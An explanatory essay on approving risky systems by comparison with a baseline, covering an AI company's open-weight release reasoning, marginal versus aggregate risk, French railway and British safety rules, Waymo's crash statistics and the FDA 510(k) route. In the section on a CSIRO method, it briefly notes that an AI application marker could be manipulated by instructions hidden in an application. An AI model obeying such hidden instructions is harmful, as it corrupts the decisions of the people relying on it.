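# Approving AI Deployments by Comparison with a Baseline: Whether No Increase in Total Risk Justifies Release

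## What it means to compare an AI release with a baseline

Regulators and AI companies have two broad ways to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. They can set a limit on the risk it poses, or they can ask whether risk with the system is higher than in a comparison case, such as the human driver it replaces, an earlier or rival product, or the world in a given year. A baseline-comparison standard permits a release if risk is no higher, or not meaningfully higher, than in a stated comparison case, called the baseline. Such standards exist for railways, driverless cars and medical devices, and several AI companies have included versions of them in their policies for large language models.

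The AI company Thinking Machines reasoned this way about two of its own language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter the model, and the company cannot undo the release. Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. It tested the models for dangerous knowledge and misuse, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to bring out their most harmful abilities. The internal results were similar to those of other open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk".

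The argument is that someone who wants help with a cyberattack can already download a model about as good as Inkling, so releasing Inkling barely helps the attacker and makes the world no riskier. This is a claim about the change in risk, and it would hold equally well whether the existing models made almost no harm possible or a great deal of it. But Thinking Machines called a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility or ease of customisation might make harmful abilities easier to use.

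### Absolute, marginal and aggregate risk

Safety engineers usually express risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Absolute risk is the total risk from a system or set of systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit does not depend on a comparison with other aircraft. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between the world with a release and the baseline.

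*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) compares absolute and comparative safety objectives. In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely in a particular setting, and the objective is what the developer has to show. An absolute objective might be that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A common comparative objective for driverless cars is that they be at least as safe as human drivers.

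Aggregate risk is the risk from all deployed systems together, including their interactions. It can differ greatly from what the marginal figures suggest, because each addition looks smaller when the baseline is already dangerous. Suppose one AI model carries a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company releases another with an independent 1% chance. The aggregate rises from 1% to 1.99%, so the second model's marginal risk is almost the same as its absolute risk. A commenter under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagined three developers with an independent 80% chance each. Two of them together give a 96% chance of catastrophe, and all three give 99.2%. Each developer can therefore say truthfully that its presence adds only 3.2 percentage points. These three marginal risks sum to 9.6 points, although the aggregate risk is 99.2%.

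### What such a standard has to specify

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines for the most capable AI models: human performance on a given task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a model passes. A model that helps an amateur write malware better than any tool of 2023 could, but slightly worse than a rival's model already on the market, would fail if the baseline were the world of 2023 and pass if it were the rival's model. European transport regulators have a principle for new systems, "globally at least as good", which uses the existing state of the art as the baseline.

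A baseline can also be fixed or moving. A fixed baseline stays tied to one date or state, whatever is released afterwards, while a moving baseline includes each new release once it is out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes problems with both in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors keep weaker protections, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. A moving baseline adapts, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a rule allows any release that adds up to 2% to the risk already in the world. If every developer uses the full allowance, ten releases raise the total by 22% and thirty-five double it, even though each release follows the rule. With a fixed baseline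 and the same 2% limit, the second release would fail. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a conference paper that reviews AI developers' safety policies, finds them inconsistent about which type they use.

Then there is the unit. A standard may compare risk per use (per mile, per patient, per query) or risk in total, and the two can point in opposite directions. The basic sum is

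total expected harm = exposure × chance of harm per use × severity

where exposure is how much people use the system. Say that people put a million questions a month to a medical chatbot, and that two answers in every 100,000 injure someone. That makes 20 injuries a month. A new version halves the chance to one in 100,000, people like it better, and use triples to three million questions. Injuries rise to 30. Risk per use has halved and the total has gone up by half, because a half times three is one and a half. With severity unchanged, the total falls only when use grows by a smaller factor than the one by which risk per use shrinks.

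Whether the world is worse off depends on where the extra two million questions came from. If nobody would otherwise have asked them, the new version has added ten injuries, which have to be weighed against any good the answers did. If people used to ask another chatbot with the old error rate, its answers were injuring 40 people a month. The right baseline was then 60 injuries, and the new version has cut the total in half. So even a careful comparison of two products cannot show how total injuries change without some estimate of what the new use displaces. For accidents such as bad health advice, Williams and colleagues expect harm to grow with the number of people exposed.

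Expected harm is an average, so two systems with the same expected harm can differ greatly in their risk of catastrophe. For example, one system might kill ten people a year in ten separate accidents, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. The expected toll is ten deaths a year for both. A regulator who compared one year's records would very probably find ten deaths against none and prefer the system that could kill 10,000. This matters for software in particular, since many copies of one model can share a fault and fail together. Unlike a standard that compares averages, the absolute objective from Buhl and colleagues addresses the risk of such catastrophes directly, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths.

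The last choice is how large a difference counts. Every test has a smallest difference it can detect, so in practice a rule of "no increase" means that nobody has found an increase, though it sounds stricter than "no meaningful increase". Companies mostly choose the looser wording. Williams and colleagues quote OpenAI's condition that weakening its safeguards (measures such as refusals and access limits that reduce a model's risk) must "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar provision that used the word "small". Thinking Machines wrote "material" and added "not likely", which requires a judgement about confidence as well as size. Without a number or a procedure, these words leave most of the decision to whoever applies them.

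### Why a difference is often easier to measure than a total

Williams and colleagues write that the absolute risk from an AI model is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. They add that comparisons can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

Suppose that *N* people a year attempt some attack, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that each success does harm *S*. There may be no good estimate of *N* or *S*, but researchers can still estimate *p* by experiment, both for people who have the new model and for people who have only the baseline tools. The difference measures the model's uplift, which is how much more a person can do with it. The change in expected harm is *N* × *S* × (*p* with the model − *p* at baseline). Since *N* and *S* are positive, researchers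 can tell whether risk goes up or down from the difference in *p* alone.

The size of the increase in expected harm still depends on *N* and *S*. If the model lifts the success rate from 2% to 3%, expected harm grows by half, which could mean one extra death in a century or thousands every year. A standard of "no increase" can be applied without estimating *N* and *S*, but a standard of "no meaningful increase" cannot if "meaningful" refers to harm in the world. The looser wording therefore brings back much of the measurement problem that comparison was supposed to avoid. Canceling *N* and *S* also assumes that they are the same with and without the release. A release that attracts more attackers changes *N*, and a test of *p* would miss that change.

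Comparison is harder when nobody can check even the individual outcomes. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO, proposes a method for this case. The name stands for marginal risk assessment without ground truth, where "ground truth" means the correct answers normally used to score a system. The paper gives four reasons why these may be missing. Some answers are unknowable, such as what a defendant would have done on bail when the court kept him in custody. Others arrive years late, as when fraud by an approved supplier surfaces, or take too much expert time to establish. Some organisations could collect the answers but prefer not to.

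Chen and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk of the new system minus the risk of the baseline, where "risk" is a list of separate quantities that includes safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. Since they cannot observe these directly, they compare the two systems on proxies of three sorts:

- Predictability is how far a system gives the same output when an evaluator repeats or rewords the input.
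- Capability covers benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost.
- Interaction dominance comes from automatically scored games between the systems, for example contests in which each tries to shift the other's stated beliefs.

One system dominates another if it is no worse on every chosen dimension and strictly better on at least one. When results conflict across dimensions, the evaluator must call the systems incomparable and name the further tests or assumptions that could settle the comparison. This rule is sensible because it stops an evaluator from trading a loss of security against a gain in speed without saying so.

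Chen and colleagues' worked case is an organisation that scores applications. Two people mark each one from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if the weighted totals differ by more than a threshold, such as one point. The organisation wants to replace one of the two markers with a language model. Chen and colleagues had each application marked ten times and also tried paraphrased and reordered versions. Both the human markers and the model were stable, though the model was slightly more sensitive to wording and marked at a systematically different level. It agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and the rate at which the third marker had to step in changed. Scores also shifted mildly in ways that may favour large vendors. The model sped up the work but opened new routes of attack, such as instructions hidden in an application to manipulate the marker. Chen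 and colleagues report these results without figures, and the case covers only the first two of the method's four phases, so it doesn't reach a verdict. The dominance rule would probably return "incomparable" on findings this mixed.

The method cannot show whether either system is right, since a marker who gave every application a 3 would be perfectly predictable. Capability is also an awkward proxy, because Chen and colleagues count higher scores as better performance while assuming that more capability, if uncontrolled, means more potential for harm. The case study depends most on the premises that the human process carries tolerable risk and that the AI brings no new kind of risk that overwhelms existing safeguards. An organisation deciding on a release would want to find out whether the second premise is true, but the method assumes it.

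### The general case for comparison

Even so, there is a strong case for baseline-comparison standards. They don't require an agreed figure for acceptable risk, and none exists for advanced AI. Two parties can agree that a release should not make things worse even if they would never agree on such a figure. Aviation could settle on one in a billion because engineers had long records of how components fail. Ziosi and colleagues observe that AI developers instead mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra protections, as a stand-in for likelihood and severity. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that numerical estimates of AI risk, where they exist, often come from consulting experts. A regulator who insisted on an absolute limit today would have to choose a number with little evidence to support it, then test systems against it with methods that are not precise enough.

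Comparison also avoids blocking a replacement that is safer than what exists. If people doing a job injure ten members of the public in every million cases, an AI system would injure six, and the regulator's ceiling for new systems is five, then refusing the system means four more injuries per million cases for as long as the refusal lasts. The regulator could apply the ceiling to people as well, but few societies would stop driving or practising medicine until humans met it. For much the same reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and to ask whether AI models present risks beyond those that society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. A rule that ignored the baseline could restrict a model for providing information that is already in any library. Williams and colleagues, who are critical of comparison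 with competitors, call the wider practice of measuring against a baseline generally sensible.

The first of these arguments proves somewhat less than it seems to. A standard that requires only "no worse" still accepts the baseline's level of risk, which nobody needs to have judged acceptable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people usually tolerate an existing process because it has not failed badly or because nothing better is available. That may be good enough for human driving, which societies have regulated and insured for a century, but it is harder to say the same of last year's AI models. On these grounds, *marginal risk is bs* objects to the whole concept as a way for a developer to ask only "how much worse will I make things, if I build one more?"

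The objection is much weaker against a replacement, because the old risk goes away as the new one arrives. It is stronger against the release of Inkling, which did not replace any of the earlier open-weight models. Those models are still on people's computers, so the defence of the release has to be that Inkling adds no significant risk.

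## Railways and driverless cars, judged against what they replace

A new metro line or a driverless taxi mostly carries people who would otherwise have travelled another way, so in transport the new risk often replaces the old one. Railway regulators have also been comparing new systems with existing ones for long enough to settle details that AI companies leave open, such as which existing system counts as comparable and whether a gain in one place can offset a loss in another.

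### The French railway rule

In France, a new transport system, or a modified part of an old one, must give passengers, staff and third parties an overall level of safety at least equivalent to that of the existing system or comparable systems. The designer also has to take account of progress in technical standards and of operating experience. French engineers call this rule GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), while the law uses a near-synonym, *globalement au moins équivalent*, or GAME. The rule is now Article 3 of *Décret n° 2017-440* (2017). It was previously Article 5 of a 2003 decree, quoted in an early guide by STRMTG, the state service that supervises the safety of metros, trams and ski lifts.

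STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) takes "globally" to mean that a designer can offset a weakness in one piece of equipment with an improvement in another, or with an operating rule. If a new tram brakes less sharply than the old one, the operator might run it more slowly. But reducing accidents that hurt individuals, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian, cannot offset an increase in accidents that hurt many people at once, such as derailments and fires, even if average risk falls. STRMTG's reasons are that the larger accidents are severe and the public is particularly averse to them.

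STRMTG also does not count the lives a new tram line may well save by taking drivers off the road. It argues that counting them would inevitably make future systems less safe. So a tram that is less safe than existing trams fails, even in a city where it would reduce total deaths. This rule seems harsh, but designers can usually meet it, because another operator has already built a tram that does. It would be harder to defend for a new technology whose designers had no such model to copy.

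The choice of reference system matters most because it sets the level of safety to reach. The reference must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect, and STRMTG prefers a recent one. It must do a similar job in similar conditions, so designers must compare metros with metros and trams with trams. It should be in France or, failing that, in the EU or a country with equivalent rules. A designer may use different references for different parts of a system, but must then carefully examine how the parts fit together. The designer must also list every difference between the new system and its reference, and between the standards that applied to the reference and those now in force.

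STRMTG states that equivalence to an unsatisfactory system cannot justify opening a new one. This rule answers much of the complaint that a "no worse" test accepts whatever risk the baseline carries. It also guards against a gradual decline in safety over successive comparisons, since each new system must meet current standards as well as match an older one.

STRMTG recommends comparison with a reference system only where no suitable recognised standard applies, and designers must first follow any binding technical rules. Where neither standards nor comparison will do, as with a real innovation, it recommends an explicit risk analysis. STRMTG also considers a purely numerical demonstration unsuitable for a whole transport system, because too many factors interact, though it may suit a single function.

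The French government's *Décret n° 2022-664* (2022) sets a similar rule for local passenger railways. Each line must be at least as safe as it was, or as safe as lines with comparable services, and operators seeking new authorisations must show this with the EU's risk-assessment method. The European Commission also introduced common safety targets for whole networks, so that the railway's current safety performance would not fall in any member state. A country could in principle miss such a target even if every new line had passed its own comparison, for example because traffic grew or old track wore out.

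### Two other railway tests

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB alongside two other ways to decide what risk is acceptable. One is the British test, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets an upper limit for a member of the public, about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and rarely asks for further measures when the risk is below about 1 in a million.

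ALARP can be stricter than GAMAB or more lenient. Suppose a new signalling system is twice as safe as the old one, and a cheap extra sensor would halve the risk again. GAMAB lets the designer leave the sensor out, but ALARP does not. Now suppose the new system is slightly less safe than the old one, and closing the gap would cost £100 million and prevent one death in a century. GAMAB requires the spending, but ALARP probably doesn't.

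Railways often apply ALARP with a coloured matrix of probability against severity. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) describes a matrix in which risks in green cells are acceptable and those in red cells are not, while those in yellow cells call for measures whose cost does not outweigh the improvement. Van Veen points out that the matrix's users choose the values along its edges. The result can therefore depend on a judgement that the finished chart does not show.

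The other test, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the people least likely to die. Its limit comes from a short calculation:

1. In developed countries, death rates are lowest between the ages of 5 and 15. The standard counts deaths connected with technology, such as transport, machines and sports equipment, and leaves out illness and congenital conditions. It puts the rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, or 1 in 5,000.
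2. A new system should not noticeably increase that rate.
3. Nobody uses only one technical system. The standard assumes that each person is exposed to about 20.
4. Dividing the rate among them gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵, so one system may cause at most one death a year per 100,000 people exposed.

An engineer can then turn this into a limit per hour. If the most exposed passengers spend 500 hours a year on trains, their risk of death must not exceed 10⁻⁵ ÷ 500, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The standard sets stricter limits for systems whose accidents could kill many people.

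Dividing by 20 is a simple way to deal with aggregate risk, since twenty systems that each used their full allowance would together add up to 1 in 5,000. If people came to depend on 40 systems, each one's share would have to be halved, and the standard has no mechanism for that. Its starting figure is also dated, since children of these ages in western Europe now die from all causes at roughly half that rate. The standard also limits each person's risk but not the total number of deaths, so a system that exposes ten million people to a risk of 10⁻⁵ each can kill 100 of them a year and still pass.

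Human driving would fail this test. About 40,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the US die on the roads each year, which is around 12 deaths per 100,000 people, or 12 times the MEM limit. A driverless car that only matched human drivers would pose a level of risk that railway engineers would not approve in a new train.

### Positive risk balance and the careful driver

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry judged automated driving by comparison with human driving. Under its second rule, licensing an automated system is justifiable only if the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Its third rule accepts risks that technology cannot avoid, as long as the balance is positive. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law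 professor at the University of Miami, say in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that the German car industry in particular has taken this as its guide. They define positive risk balance slightly more loosely, as a computer driver being no less safe than a human one and ideally safer, so a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would meet their definition but not the commission's.

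According to STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), the French transport code applies the country's railway rule, GAME, directly to automated road vehicles that carry passengers, and the same requirements cover automated freight.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding human baseline. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without those vehicles.

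The average crash rate includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. If impaired drivers cover a tenth of all miles and crash six times as often as careful ones, the average rate is one and a half times the careful rate. A car 10% safer than average would still crash 35% more often than a careful driver, so it would satisfy the German commission but fail the first British aim.

The second British aim concerns the roads as a whole. It accounts for changes in how much people travel and for what transport they would otherwise have used, including the shifts between kinds of transport that STRMTG excludes. A fleet could meet the first aim and miss the second if it put enough extra traffic on the road.

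### How many miles and how many lives

Two studies from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, have shaped the argument about what evidence these standards need. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car had that same death rate, the chance of it covering *n* miles without a death would be

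e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*)

The chance that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have no deaths falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. So a fleet that drove that far without a death could claim, with 95% confidence, to be no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

The fleet needs to drive much farther if deaths occur during the test. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a death rate 20% below the human one, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. Human drivers would cause about 120 deaths over that distance and the safer cars about 96. Counts of this size vary by about ten from chance alone, so a shorter test could easily miss the improvement. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to detect.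 If the cars' true death rate were 80% lower, the same kind of calculation gives roughly 600 million miles.

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, examines how long society should wait before allowing driverless cars. It compares a policy of allowing them once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across many possible futures, the early policy nearly always saved more lives. The difference reached hundreds of thousands of lives in some futures, and more than half a million in some of the longer projections.

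Most of that gain cannot come from the 10% improvement itself. If driverless cars did a fifth of all driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, a 10% improvement in safety would save 800 people a year and a 75% improvement would save 6,000. Five years of the 10% improvement would save 4,000 people, while reaching the 75% improvement one year sooner would save an extra 5,200. The case for early release therefore depends mainly on whether deployment speeds up improvement or adoption, and a serious accident that turned the public against the cars could slow both.

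Koopman and Widen object that early release shifts risk from future road users to present ones. This is a good objection to releasing cars that are more dangerous than the drivers they replace, and they suggest that the industry has indirectly relied on this trade-off. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the policy in *The Enemy of Good*, which requires cars to be safer than human drivers from the start. Someone on the road today could still be hurt in a crash that a later version would have avoided, but on average that person is already safer than with human drivers.

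### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has by now driven far enough to test some of this. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page that the company updates regularly, compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, whoever was at fault:

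| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The second is based on about 183, where human drivers would have had just over 1,000. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, a standard way to handle counts of rare events. Three observed crashes are compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes is between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is exact. The interval for all injury crashes is narrower, from 79% to 85%.

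The benchmark is approximate. Waymo's researchers started with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate, and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. They then gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Location makes a large difference, with 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in Phoenix. They also raised the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. They did not correct the serious-injury and airbag figures in this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

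Counting crashes per mile can make a driverless car look more dangerous than human drivers who collide just as often. In Waymo's example, two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, which is one crash in 200 miles. If a driverless car also travels 100 miles and collides with a vehicle outside its fleet, it has one crash in 100 miles. It looks twice as dangerous, although every driver in the example had one collision per 100 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes for both human drivers and driverless cars.

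The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

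The IIHS results varied by city. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's 90% injury reduction in San Francisco doesn't contradict the 35% figure, because it is for a different outcome, later miles and a benchmark weighted by neighbourhood. The two figures show that a safety claim can depend heavily on how the analyst constructs the comparison.

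Other operators do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that reports to the US regulator. This method cannot show whether any of those companies' cars crash less often than human drivers, because a company could have the same mix of crashes as humans at twice the rate.

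Waymo has also not yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result on whether its cars cause fewer deaths, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the RAND threshold of 275 million, but that threshold assumes no deaths, and Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles, which would mean 3.7 deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet no safer than average would still have a 12% chance of one death or none over that distance. The national rate is also only a rough guide to city streets, where speeds are lower.

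The answer may not be far off. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet added about 100 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would pass 600 million early in 2028. In the meantime, Waymo points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but past crashes cannot include any new kind of accident that driverless cars might cause.

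Whether the total number of crashes falls depends on what Waymo's trips replace. Its injury-crash rate is 18% of the human one, so 100 Waymo miles produce about as many injury crashes as 18 human miles, and the total falls if they replace more than 18 miles of human driving. Waymo is mistaken in arguing that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased. Crashes would increase from the first mile if all its miles were extra, while mileage would have to grow more than fivefold if its cars replaced every human driver. The total probably does fall, as Waymo concludes, because its riders would often have driven or taken another taxi. For injuries to rise, more than four-fifths of its miles would have to be additional, counting the distance its cars travel empty and the trips people would otherwise have made by bus or on foot.

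### Koopman's objections

Koopman accepts that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers on average, but he thinks this is far from enough. He told Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, that a system should reach an acceptable level on several separate measures, including net risk, risk transfer and negligent behaviour, before engineers optimise anything.

One of Koopman's objections is to the human baseline. Koopman and Widen imagine a new car with advanced safety equipment, driving in good weather on empty streets, whose makers compare it with an average driver in a 12-year-old car on dangerous roads in snow. The new car could easily come out safer even with a poor computer driver. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. In a related problem that Koopman and Widen call risk subsidy, the safety gained from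 automatic emergency braking hides the danger added by the computer driver. They cite a study of a human-supervised automation feature, which estimated that crashes rose by 11% when drivers switched it on, although the cars still did much better than the national average.

Waymo has a fairly good reply. Its benchmark covers the same areas and kinds of street, and an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared its cars with recent models that have modern safety equipment. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% against the newer cars, so better equipment explains little of the gap. There is still no direct test against sober, attentive drivers, because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive. Anyone who tries to apply the British standard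 with crash statistics will have the same problem. But the margin is wide enough that if careful drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below theirs.

Koopman and Widen also worry about risk transfer, where total harm falls but some group is worse off. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of driverless cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. European Commission ethics advisers recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face more risk, even if the total falls. Their recommendation follows the same instinct as the French refusal to trade collective accidents for individual ones, but applies it to groups of people.

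Waymo's data contain no sign of such a transfer among the broad categories of road user. Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. But the data cannot rule out a transfer to smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or people in a particular district. Koopman (2024) pointed out that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department happened in the Tenderloin, a poor neighbourhood. That is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence without figures for the number of robotaxis and emergency calls in the district.

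Banning every transfer of risk would also do harm. In Goodall's example, a regulator who refused the car would let 900 more people die to protect 100 others. It would be much better to make the manufacturer fix the danger to pedestrians, but if no fix exists, the regulator has to choose between the two groups.

A good average safety record does not excuse negligence, such as when a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing. Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves 1,000 lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold the computer driver to the same standard of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible. A regulator could apply that standard without refusing the whole fleet, because courts can make a company pay for a negligent crash while its cars stay on the road, much as they do with a bus company whose driver runs a red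 light. Negligence is a strong reason to impose liability and require repairs, but a weaker reason to keep a safer fleet off the road.

Koopman and Widen also warn against leaving out crashes that were legally someone else's fault. Their example is a robotaxi that brakes unpredictably, so that other drivers run into it twice as often as they run into human-driven cars. The company could blame the other driver every time. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, and injuries in front-to-rear collisions were 48% below the benchmark, a much smaller improvement than the 96% at intersections. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

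Some bad driving never appears in injury figures. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, an essay by Koopman, lists driverless cars blocking fire trucks and driving past stopped school buses. If a car blocks a fire truck, someone in a burning building can die without a crash, so a comparison of crash rates would miss the death.

The public may also want more than a small improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a survey in which people found driverless cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable only if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's injury-crash rate is between five and six times better than the benchmark, and its serious-crash rate is about twenty times better.

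### One fault in a whole fleet

Human drivers make their mistakes mostly independently, but every car in a fleet can run the same software and so share its faults. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its "Full Self-Driving" test software let them roll slowly through some stop signs. These cars were not driverless, since a person had to supervise them, and Tesla had deliberately programmed them to do this at low speed when they detected no one nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and it removed it with a software update.

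One design decision had made tens of thousands of those cars break the same traffic law, but a comparison of injury rates would have shown nothing wrong with them. A human driver who chooses to roll through a stop sign does so in only one car. The update that removed the behaviour also reached the fleet, and a faulty update could have spread just as widely.

Koopman and Widen fear that such an update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could reverse it. They also cite outside shocks, such as a power cut that disables traffic lights and confuses hundreds of cars at once. These common-cause failures weaken any forecast that treats crashes as independent events, as Waymo does when it calculates its confidence intervals. The intervals show how much its crash count might vary by chance if the cars keep behaving as they have, but its 271 million miles cannot rule out a rare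 fault that has not yet appeared. A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending each update to a few cars first, but a power cut would still affect all the cars in a city at once.

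## Medical devices approved as equivalent to earlier ones

STRMTG does not let a designer justify a new tram by comparing it with an unsatisfactory old one. US law on medical devices is more permissive. For fifty years, manufacturers have usually been able to bring a new device to market by showing that it is equivalent to one already on sale, even if nobody tested the older device in patients. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the new device, the next manufacturer can use it as the comparison, so the baseline moves with each clearance.

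### How the 510(k) route works

The route takes its name from a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It has four steps:

1. The manufacturer chooses a predicate, which is the older device it will compare with. The FDA tells applicants that this is usually a recently cleared device, but that any legally marketed one may serve, including those already on sale before the law of 1976.
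2. The manufacturer shows that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
3. The FDA compares the technology. If it is the same, the devices are "substantially equivalent". If it differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
4. The FDA clears the device for sale, which makes it a possible predicate for others.

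The evidence of equivalence is mostly technical descriptions and laboratory tests. According to the FDA's *Medical devices*, a notice about withdrawing clearances, the law requires clinical data only when the agency considers them necessary.

The stricter route is premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must provide scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98% of reviewed devices come through 510(k).

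Shapiro considers this the right approach for most devices, and he has a good case for small changes. If a company adds a new size of catheter, a clinical trial would cost a lot and probably reveal little. Ten years of experience with the existing sizes may be better evidence than a trial with 200 patients. But this is true only if the predicate has a good record that someone has checked, and the change really is small.

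### The 1976 compromise

Congress created this route in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sorted devices into three classes by risk. James O'Reilly, a law professor who helped negotiate the text, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019) that the drafters did not want to copy the cost and complexity of drug approval. They meant substantial equivalence to be a temporary bridge between new devices and those already on the market.

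Congress intended the riskiest class of devices to go through premarket approval, but it let them use the 510(k) route until the FDA either required approval or moved them to a lower class. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for making those decisions. Nineteen types of high-risk device, including metal-on-metal hips, could still reach patients through 510(k) at the end of 2012.

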